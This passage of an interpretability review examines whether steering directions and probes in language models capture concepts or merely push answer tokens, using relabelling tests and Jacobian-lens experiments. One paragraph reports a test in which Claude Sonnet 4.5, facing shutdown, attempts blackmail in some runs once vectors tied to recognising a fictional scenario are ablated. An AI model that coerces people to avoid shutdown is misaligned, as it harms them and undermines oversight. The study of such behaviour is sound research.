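For example, suppose the direction runs from taboo to expected, and the old tokens were A for taboo, in the first row, and C for expected, in the third. A test prompt might list Z for normal, X for expected and Y for taboo, in that order. If the direction follows the label, it raises X relative to Y. If it follows the token's place in its series, it raises Z relative to X, because Z corresponds to C and X to A. If it follows the row, it raises Y, which is now in the third row, relative to Z, which is in the first.

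| Model | Label | Place in series | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

*Changes in log-likelihood margins over the 108 conditions, without subtracting random directions.*

Place in the series has the largest effect in three models, where the row hardly matters. In Qwen, the label has the largest effect, but the direction also moves the answer towards the old place and the old row, so even there a substantial part of the effect does not depend on the norm.

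The unsteered models classified only 47 to 51 per cent of the NormBank items correctly, where guessing would give 33 per cent, so confusion about the codes could have distorted the result. To address this, Gao and colleagues asked the models simple questions, such as which identifier means taboo, and excluded the 10 of 72 combinations of model, assignment and identifiers that failed. They also repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs that a model had solved under all six letter codes. Place in the series still had an effect of 1.46 on these pairs, 0.43 more than the label's effect.

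The effect shrinks when the identifiers change from A/B/C to X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In Mistral it falls from 4.68 to 0.97 and 0.32, respectively. The corresponding values are 2.66, 1.55 and 0.43 in Qwen, and 3.36, 0.28 and 0.42 in Gemma. This transfer is partial, whereas a push on the letters A, B and C alone would not transfer at all and a push on an abstract position in a series should transfer almost fully. Gao and colleagues warn against concluding that the models represent such a position. Partial transfer could also arise if the output directions for C, Z and 3 overlap, as they might for tokens that often end short lists.

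One reason to swap the original tokens before trying new ones is that the swap makes an output-token direction much easier to detect. After the swap, such a direction pushes the answer the wrong way, whereas with new tokens its effect may just become weak, which is hard to interpret.

### Where the direction comes from

The same fitting procedure produced different kinds of direction at different depths. Gao and colleagues scaled the directions from four depths to the same length and measured their effects under the five new codes, this time as changes in the probabilities of the options.

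| Depth | Old-token effect | Old-token effect minus label effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the models, the direction followed the label more than the old token. By three quarters of the depth, it followed the old token more in all four models. Vectors of equal length can differ in influence because some layers are more sensitive than others, but sensitivity alone would not reverse the sign of the difference.

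Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found a similar change when they read hidden states instead of steering them. They fitted a linear readout of whether a proposed answer was correct, using only prompts in which Yes meant correct. At half depth, the readout's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.786 on prompts in which Yes meant correct and 0.781 on prompts in which No meant correct. At nine tenths of the depth, the AUROCs were 0.813 and 0.648.

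The old-token effect also depends on the token position where the direction is extracted. When Gao and colleagues extracted the direction at the end of the scenario, before the question and the answer options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Restoring the direction's original length raised the effect only to 0.009. The effect also stayed near zero when they added the direction at the end of the scenario instead of at the last prompt token.

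The earlier direction's label effect of only 0.007 does not show that it cleanly represents the norm, because the direction barely changed the answers in any way. One possible reason is that, at three quarters of the depth, the later tokens already held most of the relevant information from the scenario. Gao and colleagues accept that earlier states may contain information about the norm that this intervention does not reveal.

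The triage experiments suggest that information about a concept can be present early in a prompt and harder to find later. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trained probes to detect emergencies from activity in one late layer. On the patient's story, the probes had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, the AUROCs were 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, about chance, for Qwen3-8B. A direction fitted at the last token, where the model is preparing its answer letter, may therefore be based on a weaker concept signal.

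Fraile Navarro and colleagues also traced direct contributions to the letters' logits in the Gemma models. Features most active on the answer instructions and options supplied over 91 per cent of the total, counting positive and negative contributions alike, while the medical features they had identified supplied none. This analysis covers only the direct path to the output, so the medical features could still have influenced the letter through earlier computation. When they intervened on features and directions linked to the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of the 60 answers changed. The contributions are therefore weak evidence about what causes the choice.

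### Output-derived directions on the same test

Gao and colleagues also ran the relabelling test on output-derived controls. They built several from training prompts, scaled each to the fitted direction's length and added them under the five new codes.

| Direction | Old-token effect | Old-token effect minus label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| Mean gradient of the letter margin | 0.417 | 0.526 |
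| Main direction of those gradients | 0.398 | 0.505 |
| Difference between unembedding rows | 0.152 | 0.212 |
| Output-sensitive part of the fitted direction | 0.390 | 0.462 |

The mean gradient is the pulled-back output direction. A gradient computed under one code can contain part of the concept, so it could have followed the label after relabelling, but it followed the old token more strongly than the fitted direction did. Pushing on the output is therefore enough to produce the pattern on NormBank. The unembedding difference also produced the pattern, but less strongly, as expected with a quarter of the layers remaining.

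At its natural length, the output-sensitive part retained 96.3 per cent of the old-token effect on average, as expected, since its subspace contains most of the gradient. The figure varied only from 93 to 104 per cent between models.

Gao and colleagues add that removing the output-sensitive part did not make the direction follow the label. The remainder had a label effect of only 0.006, or 0.007 when they scaled it to full length. But the label effect is also a change in the margin between two letters, and the remainder is nearly orthogonal to the gradients of all such margins. The remainder could therefore hardly have moved the answer towards the right label, even if it represented the norm perfectly.

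### When the label wins

On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither, Gao and colleagues found the same split between models. The old-token effect exceeded the label effect by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama, averaged over the new codes. In Qwen the label effect was larger, by 1.97, and it was larger under all five codes.

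Qwen was also the most accurate model on this task under most codes, at 61 to 83 per cent, while Mistral's accuracy was 36 to 45 per cent. Perhaps a direction follows the label more readily in a model that is good at both the task and the codes. However, Gemma's results favoured the old token most, even though its accuracy was 64 to 67 per cent, so accuracy can't fully explain the difference.

The average result reversed on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people rated as bad, ok or good. The label effect was 0.07 to 0.20 on the probability scale, the old-token effect was −0.02 to 0.10, and the label effect was larger on average under every new code. But under three of the codes one model favoured the old token, under another code two models did, and under the remaining code none did.

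| New code (A / B / C) | Label effect | Old-token effect | Models favouring the old token |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad / good / ok | 0.196 | 0.102 | 0 of 4 |
| good / bad / ok | 0.112 | 0.025 | 1 of 4 |
| ok / bad / good | 0.156 | 0.030 | 1 of 4 |
| ok / good / bad | 0.142 | 0.047 | 1 of 4 |
| good / ok / bad | 0.067 | −0.023 | 2 of 4 |

Something other than the task may have caused the difference. Gao and colleagues used different prompts, a strength of 1.0 and pairs of unrelated actions in this experiment. They also steered three of the models at earlier layers than on NormBank: layer 16 instead of 23 in Llama and Mistral, and layer 20 instead of 31 in Gemma. On NormBank, directions from halfway through the models also followed the label. Running Social Chemistry at the later layers would show whether the reversal comes from the task or the depth, but the depth sweep, the 108 conditions and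 the projection cover only NormBank.

Jang and colleagues report an independent case of a direction that mostly follows the concept. They fitted the direction on prompts in which Yes meant correct, added it at an intermediate layer, and measured the margin of the response meaning "correct" over the one meaning "incorrect". Per unit of steering, the margin rose by 2.39 logits when the answers were Yes and No, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B did. Random directions had essentially no effect. Applying the formula for two codes to the letters gives 0.88 for the concept and 0.42 for a preference for A. So the direction carries over to letters absent from its fitting prompts, although part of its effect depends on which letter means "correct".

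Even a direction that follows the label may not represent the intended concept. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector in Gemma-3-4B to favour correct answers, then used it on questions about social bias and safety. It favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. As with their correctness probes, relabelling the answers can't reveal this.

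### Directions fitted over balanced codes

Researchers can also vary the answer codes during fitting so that no token consistently stands for the target. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* randomised which of A and B was the positive option, to avoid extracting a vector for the letter itself. Its vectors still often worked better with one letter than the other, so randomising the letters during fitting does not guarantee that a vector will work equally well with both.

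In the four-number model, the late difference of means is (2, 0, 2, 0) when A means true and (2, 0, −2, 0) when A means false. Balancing the two labellings by averaging these directions removes the token and leaves (2, 0, 0, 0), which contains only the concept. Adding this average at the late state does not change the answer, because the last block no longer uses the concept coordinate.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report a direction of this kind for NormBank. They fitted a direction under each of the six codes and averaged them. The average was about 75 per cent as long as a typical single-code direction, whereas the average of six unrelated directions of equal length would be 41 per cent as long, so the directions had a good deal in common across codes. Gao and colleagues then rescaled the average to the original direction's length and repeated the test with 108 conditions.

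| Model | Direction from one code | Direction from six codes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 |

*Effect of place in the series minus label effect. Negative values mean that the label has the larger effect.*

In Llama and Gemma, the effect switched from following the token to following the label, and in Mistral it nearly did. But the effect under the original code weakened from 4.62 to 1.26. A researcher who compared the two directions only under that code would have preferred the one that mostly pushes the output toward particular letters.

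When the answers were the words taboo, normal and expected, the balanced direction had a larger effect than the original (3.91 against 2.85). This is limited support for a concept, because a direction that merely raised those words would have the same advantage. Gao and colleagues made such a direction from prompts that named a label and gave no scenario, and its effect on the label words was 2.62. But its effect was only 0.11 to 0.28 in the other answer formats, so raising the label words is unlikely to explain why the balanced direction follows the label when the answers are letters.

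Gao and colleagues tested the balanced direction with the same six assignments they had used to fit it. Jang and colleagues provide some evidence on unseen codes, though only for reading a judgement from the hidden state. They gave a model the same input with different instructions and, without using correctness labels, found the directions along which the hidden states differed. They then removed those directions from a readout fitted on Yes/No prompts.

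| Held-out instruction | Original readout | After removal | Readout fitted on that instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| "Is the answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

*AUROC at the last layer, averaged over models and datasets, in the experiments of Jang and colleagues.*

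A readout fitted on both the A/B and B/A codes did about as well on these instructions, so two opposite codes can be enough to find a readout direction that works under other codes. Jang and colleagues leave open whether the judgement and its expression have separate causal roles. Testing this would require steering with each.

### Checking free text

Free text has no fixed answer letter, so checking a direction on it does not depend on choosing the right codes. Gao and colleagues reproduced published steering directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. They tested each direction on questions with answers A and B and on open questions. Three language models scored the 918 open responses from 0 to 10, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of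 180.

| Behaviour | Change in A/B margin | Change in free-text score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.3 | 1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | 3.3 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The refusal direction strongly affected the choice between A and B, and the effect barely changed when the two letters swapped answers. However, the direction did not make the models refuse more in free text. Passing a relabelling test therefore does not guarantee that a direction controls behaviour outside multiple choice. The lack of increased refusal in free text may partly reflect the questions, though. The scores from one of the three judges changed by exactly 0.00, with a zero-width interval, possibly because they were already at one end of the scale.

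Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern, with no gain on the A/B questions but a clear increase in free text. Researchers using only multiple choice would have dismissed this direction. The hallucination result came mainly from the larger model, where the score rose by 2.72. In the smaller model it rose by 0.29, with a wide interval. The two kinds of test used different strengths, so their effect sizes are not comparable.

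Changing the probability of the tokens A and B can't explain a change in free text, but changing the probability of other words could. In these experiments the direction stayed active throughout the response, so it could have made the models sound sycophantic by repeatedly making words of agreement more likely. We would need output controls built from those words to distinguish this from a change in how the model weighs the user's opinion.

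## Why does a matching control undermine the claim, and what can be said in reply?

When an output control matches a fitted direction, the direction's effects no longer support the claim that it represents a concept. Researchers infer a latent representation from effects such as a change in the answers when they add the direction. If a direction built only from the answer tokens has the same effects, we should expect them whether the fitted direction represents the concept or merely makes a token more likely. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, so these effects don't favor the concept.

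The claim can still be true when the control matches, because two directions can change an answer equally through different computations. In the four-number model, the early direction and the code-balanced pullback both make the model answer A to a false statement, but the early direction changes the model's representation of whether the statement is true, while the pullback changes only the token coordinates.

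A match also applies only to the direction and layer tested. In Wu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the output direction switched more calls at the last layer than the fitted direction did. The switches at that layer are therefore not evidence that the fitted direction represents a tool, but a direction in the middle layers may still represent one.

### How far each result should move a belief

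Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between a latent representation and an output handle. The table lists invented probabilities for three results and shows the odds after each result, starting from even odds each time.

| Result | Probability if latent | Probability if output handle | Probability of latent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering raises the target answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
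| The single-code pullback matches | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The direction follows the old token after relabelling | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With even odds, the last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. For the match, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4.

A researcher who had not thought of output handles might have expected a steering gain with a probability of only 0.3 if the direction was not a latent representation. The gain would then have raised the probability of a latent representation from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The match shows that a push on the output produces the gain just as easily, so the 0.3 should have been 0.9, and the probability returns to 0.5. This correction accounts for most of the drop from 0.75 to 0.4. The remaining drop is small because a real latent representation could also match the single-code pullback.

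A researcher with good independent evidence can reasonably keep the claim after a match. If the claim's prior probability is 0.8 instead of 0.5, a match lowers it to 0.73, while a result that follows the old token lowers it to 0.31.

Multiplying the effects of both results would lower the even odds to about 0.07. This calculation is correct only if the results are independent under each reading, which is unlikely because a push on the old token would cause both. If every direction that follows the old token also matches the pullback, the match adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.1.

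The calculation also assumes that the direction is entirely a latent representation or entirely an output-token direction. But on NormBank, the old token accounted for almost four fifths of the effect and the label for the rest. For such a direction, estimating the two shares is more useful than choosing one reading.

### A real concept can match the single-code pullback

One objection is that a single-code pullback would reject real concepts. Any direction that raises the margin has a component along the gradient, whether it represents a concept or only raises a token, so a positive cosine isn't evidence against the concept.

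Comparing average effects at equal length is no better, since the pullback should do at least as well as almost any fitted direction. If we expect this result with a probability near 1 under both readings, it leaves a starting probability of 0.5 unchanged. Lowering that probability even to 0.4 requires a closer match, for example in how the two directions affect individual items and unrelated tokens.

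In the four-number model, matching the effect on the margin more closely doesn't help either. The early direction, (2, 0, 0, 0), is a latent representation of truth, and it raises the margin of A over B by 4 on every prompt under the fitting code. The single-code pullback has the same effect when shortened to (0.67, 0, 0.67, 0.67). Doubling either direction doubles its effect, so comparing individual items or dose curves can't distinguish them.

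The objection is therefore correct about the single-code pullback, which contains part of the concept as well as a push on a token. The code-balanced pullback removes the concept part, but it can still match a concept if the researcher tests only the fitting code, since (0, 0, 1, 1) also raises the margin by 4 on every prompt. When A means false, the early direction lowers the margin by 4, while the code-balanced control still raises it by 4.

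To undermine the claim, the control therefore has to match under both answer codes. A latent representation should rarely be mistaken for an output-token direction on that test, so a match under both codes counts against the claim about as strongly as following the old token does. On NormBank, the average gradient and the fitted direction both followed the old token after relabelling, so the objection does little to defend the claim about the fitted direction.

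### Directions that name a concept and promote its word

Another objection is that a direction can represent a concept and also make the model more likely to say the concept's name. A latent representation of spiders might raise the probability of the word "spider" and also help the model work out how many legs the animal has. The direction would then match an output control for "spider", even though it would not be only an output-token direction.

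The main evidence for such directions comes from the Jacobian lens. Each of its vectors is roughly an average pullback for a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) calls such a vector the "token representation", but it can also serve as an output control.

These vectors do promote their own words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models by adding the lens vectors of 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each model. In 18 of the models, 92 to 100 per cent of the words ranked first among 1,500 candidates when their own vector was added. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 per cent, but it rose to 98.7 per cent when the vectors were added 73 per cent of the way through the model.

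In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the vectors also affect reasoning in Anthropic's Claude models when the vectors' words never appear in that reasoning. Their main intervention writes the hidden state as amounts of two lens vectors plus a remainder, then swaps the two amounts. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant" becomes one with 1 unit of "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same remainder.

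The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8, though the word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer was 6. They repeated the test on 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category.

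| Experiment | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions with an unspoken step | The intermediate concept for another of its kind | The new answer came top in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| 16 kinds of question, 192 trials | For example, France for China | The new answer came top in 76 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| 8 passages in an unnamed language | For example, Spanish for French | Answers about the language changed in nearly every trial, but the model mostly continued the passage in the original language |
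| 11 passages with a fixed line length | Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | Answers about the length changed, but the line breaks did not |

*Experiments of Gurnee and colleagues. The last three used Sonnet 4.5.*

A simpler explanation is that the lens vectors of related words overlap. Swapping France for China might directly raise the score of "Beijing", and the question about a capital might only determine which China-related word ranks first. In the 19 models, the overlap between two words' lens vectors predicted how much adding one vector changed the other word's score, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

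Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate vector worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate to compute the answer.

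The line-length experiment is even harder to explain by overlap. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of the number of characters in a line. For a line of 46 characters, it answered F. After the swap it answered S, the first letter of any number in the sixties. The model never had to output the number, so raising the number's own token could not have produced the new answer.

### Which interventions are most informative

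The experiments on verbal report provide weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped either lens vectors or concept vectors. To make a concept vector, they asked the model to tell them about the concept, recorded the hidden state just before its response, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They also split each concept vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder.

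Swapping the lens vectors moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. Swapping only the lens part of the concept vectors did so in 59 per cent, and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent, although the lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. We should expect most of this contrast from the method, because the outcome is a word's score, the lens vector is the average gradient of that score, and the remainder is nearly orthogonal to the chosen lens vectors. The remainder could therefore do little to first order, just as the part of a steering direction outside the gradient subspace can't move the answer.

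The same comparison is more informative for questions with an unspoken step, because the answer is a different word from the intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a direction for each intermediate from prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the direction into a part built from 25 lens vectors and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the lens part produced the new answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they also held the intermediate's lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in 6 per cent. The result could still be partly automatic if some of the 25 vectors belonged to answer words.

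They also ablated the ten most active lens vectors at each position, but kept the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. This is good evidence that the vectors do more than determine the next token, since the ablation kept the vectors for the most likely ones.

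Their experiment on blackmail is harder to interpret. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. When the researchers ablated the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. The ablation may have removed a belief that the scenario was fake, but it may also have prevented the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which affects the rest of its response. Lowering the words' scores only at the output would show how much of the change comes from the model not writing them.

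The lens can also show a concept that the model isn't using for the task. The word for the passage's language appeared about equally often whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text, but the swap affected only answers to questions about the language and what followed from it. So appearing in the lens doesn't by itself make a concept a latent representation, because the definition also requires that the model use it.

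### What critics dispute

Gurnee and colleagues borrow the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a limited set of contents that many separate processes can use. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that their whole analysis derives from Jacobians, which pick out what the model can report, and that a workspace theory based only on reportability would be scientifically trivial. This objection counts against the experiments on verbal report, but less so against the spider and line-length results, since a vector can promote its own word without other computations using it.

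Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, accept that the lens vectors do more than support report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they also suggest that extracting concepts through output tokens may inflate the estimate of about 25 active concepts at a time. Several tokens can describe one object or scene, so the number of active lens vectors is a poor count of concepts. In a later analysis that they discuss, the contents came to about six coherent ideas in total, one or two at each layer.

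A single word may also fail to identify the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo" in a lens readout, which could be part of "photoperiodism" or another word. A match with the output direction of "photo" would be equally ambiguous.

The boundary between reasoning and output is unclear too. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues exclude these layers from the workspace. They acknowledge that they drew this boundary partly after the fact, and that next-token predictions sometimes also appear in the middle layers.

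Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, tried to separate the two roles in Qwen3-8B. The lens averages a hidden state's effects at its own position, where the model predicts the next token, and at later positions. They built one version without the same-position effects, hoping it would show only concepts, and another with only the same-position effects.

| Version of the lens | Concept score | Next-token score |
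|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Without same-position effects | 15.0 | 0.63 |
| Only same-position effects | 17.1 | 1.00 |

*Averages over six tasks in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. The concept score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an unspoken concept is among the top ten tokens. The next-token score counts how many of the last layers in a row rank the true next token first.*

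Removing the same-position effects weakened both abilities, and keeping only those effects preserved 91 per cent of the concept score. So the directions that best reveal an unspoken concept seem to be largely the ones that would make the model say it next. This fits the view that one direction can do both. However, Yan and colleagues tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an early replication from outside Anthropic, reports that the core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, but cautions that some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not generalise between models. The swaps are good evidence that some lens vectors carry concepts that later computation uses. They don't show this for every lens vector, and many swaps failed, most often where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

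### The letter A and the word "true"

These findings affect how we should interpret a match with the concept's own word, but not a match with an arbitrary letter. Only the prompt's instructions connect the letter A with truth, so if a direction still raises A after those instructions change, its effect is hard to attribute to truth. But the word "true" is connected with truth throughout the training text, so a model might well use similar directions for the concept and the word.

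Suppose the fitted direction would match the pullback of "true" with probability 0.8 if it is a latent representation, and 0.9 if it is an output handle. If we start from even odds, a match lowers the probability that it is a latent representation from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9) = 0.47. Both numbers are invented, but they show why such a match is almost uninformative. The steering effect still doesn't support the claim that the direction represents the concept, since making the model more likely to output "true" would explain it, but the match gives little further reason to reject that claim.

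Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment with both kinds of token. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these contents between the prompts flipped the answer from A to B and from B to A.

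The lens vectors of "repeat" and "switch" come from general text, so they could not have picked up the letters from a fitting set, as a probe direction can. They appear to represent a strategy that the model then converts into a letter. However, both prompts had a history ending in A, so "repeat" always led to A and "switch" to B. A history ending in B would provide the missing relabelling test, because installing "repeat" should then make the model answer B.

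Fitted directions can also align with meaningful words when no answer code is involved. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* computes directions for Qwen3-32B as the difference of means between the model's ordinary responses and its responses while playing a role, using free text in 31 languages. When the paper approximated each direction with a few lens vectors, the first one chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages. These words would be unsurprising whether the direction represents the assistant's role or makes the model use an assistant's typical vocabulary.

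Relabelling is difficult when the answer is the concept's own word. A researcher can ask the model to answer "false" whenever a statement is true, but this conflicts with the word's usual meaning, so the model may not comply. Testing a consequence of the concept is easier. For example, the prompt might explain that a door is locked if a statement is true, and ask whether a visitor needs a key. A direction that represents truth should change that answer, but one that only makes the model more likely to output "true" should not. The researcher should still vary which token means the visitor needs a key.

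### Claims that need only an output handle

Some claims don't require a latent representation. If a monitor has to predict whether a model is about to call a tool, a direction that tracks the token opening the call may be what it needs. A match with that token's output direction then explains why the monitor works and is no reason to reject it. However, at the last position before the call, the model's token probabilities already provide the prediction, so a fitted direction is useful only if it gives an earlier warning or takes less compute.

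*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for such an early warning. It trains a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the model will call a tool, and computes a steering vector from the states just before the model starts writing its reasoning. Prediction requires only that the probe be accurate on new prompts. The paper goes further and treats the steering direction as a proxy for a latent propensity to call a tool.

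The steering experiment is weaker evidence for that interpretation, because the vector stays active while the model writes. It could leave the early decision unchanged and later make the token that opens the call more likely. Adding the vector only before the reasoning begins would rule out this direct effect, though the vector could still work by changing a plan to write the token.

In other applications, the goal is to change the output. *UNBIND* (2026) is a method for stopping code models from producing particular content. It detects the relevant hidden states with one direction and changes them with another, because moving a state against the detector direction can lower the detector's score without making the unwanted token less likely.

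The method finds the second direction by estimating how removing part of the hidden state's component along a candidate direction u changes the loss on the unwanted token. To first order, the change is −η(u · h)(g · u), where h is the hidden state, g is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. The method chooses the u that raises the loss most on average. Showing that this u is only an output-token direction would not be a criticism, since the method selects it using the loss on the unwanted tokens.

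A monitor for lying has to work more broadly, because a model can lie in any wording. Even a tool-call monitor may stop working if developers change the format of the calls. A matching control can therefore be harmless for a monitor of one fixed output but a serious problem for one meant to detect a concept in any form.

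## If no output control matches, is the direction a latent representation?

No, a failed match shows only that the output controls a researcher tried don't explain the direction's effects. The direction may track something else, or it may have no effects. In the four-number model, the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) at the late state separates true from false statements perfectly but matches no output control, because adding it never changes the answer.

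Whether a failed match supports a latent representation depends on the other possible explanations. In the previous section's invented example, a latent representation had a 0.4 probability of failing to match the single-code pullback, and an output handle had a 0.1 probability. If these were the only possibilities and were equally likely at first, a failed match would make a latent representation 80 per cent likely. But suppose the direction might instead follow something else, and that such directions fail to match with probability 0.9. If each of the three possibilities starts at one third, a failed match slightly lowers the probability of a latent representation, from 0.33 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.29.

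### Readable directions that the model does not use

A probe can read a variable accurately along a direction that later layers don't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that ordinary regression tends to favour such directions. It calls a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that changing the represented value along its direction changes the output as the true relationship predicts. Its intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the actual and predicted outputs.

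Emneby and colleagues used two testbeds. One is a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to track a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The other is Llama-2-7B, prompted with the name of a person born between 1900 and 1999, followed by "was born in 19". The outcome is the average decade digit under the model's probabilities. The researchers replaced one person's component along the direction with another person's, which should move the predicted decade to the other person's.

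They compared three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimises the error in reading the variable. Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty λ on the squared weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction on the outcomes of the interventions rather than on how well it reads the variable.

| Testbed | Method | Reading error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
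|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state process | OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Birth year | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

*Results of Emneby and colleagues. Both errors are mean squared errors, and the ridge penalty is the one with the lowest intervention loss.*

OLS was the best at reading in both testbeds and the worst at intervening. On birth years, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

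The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the target, s² is its variance and n is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a component with variance 4 and covariance 1. OLS sets λ to 0 and gives this component a weight of 0.25. An unused component with variance 0.0001 might have a covariance of 0.001 by chance, and OLS gives it a weight of 10. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

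Too large a penalty also hurt, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. Accuracy on held-out data is less reliable. It showed the problem with the OLS probe for birth years, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new prompts. But in the hidden-state process, OLS read held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than ridge and still had almost no effect on the output. The theory covers regression on continuous targets and may not fully apply to logistic classifiers, which make up most probes for concepts such as truth.

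In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carries in multi-digit addition in two training stages of Olmo-3-7B. At the last prompt token, probes identified the incoming carry with an average accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent, against 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then moved the hidden state along the probe direction until its projection matched the average for the opposite carry. As controls, Dalton moved the hidden state the same distance along three random directions orthogonal to the probe direction.

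Dalton measured the log probability of the complete answer with the opposite carry minus that of the original answer. The carry direction increased this difference by 0.004 nats more than the controls in one stage and 0.002 nats less in the other, and both 95 per cent intervals included zero. An advantage of 0.004 nats would change the odds by 0.4 per cent. Dalton intervened at three token positions, and at one of them the probes' accuracy averaged only 57 and 61 per cent, so the null result there may reflect a poor direction. Dalton also notes that the test would miss a carry spread over several tokens or layers.

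Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a similar failure with a direction that generalised better. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes gains and losses that are still open from settled ones, a distinction that affects how people gamble. A difference-of-means direction from 756 prompt pairs separated the two on new prompts. But steering along it at five strengths did not change the median wager or risk rating, and the mean wager rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or "open".

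A null steering result still doesn't prove that the model ignores a direction, because the prompt may leave little room for an effect. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept's expression as the total probability of the words associated with it. To first order, adding v changes this probability by

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv),

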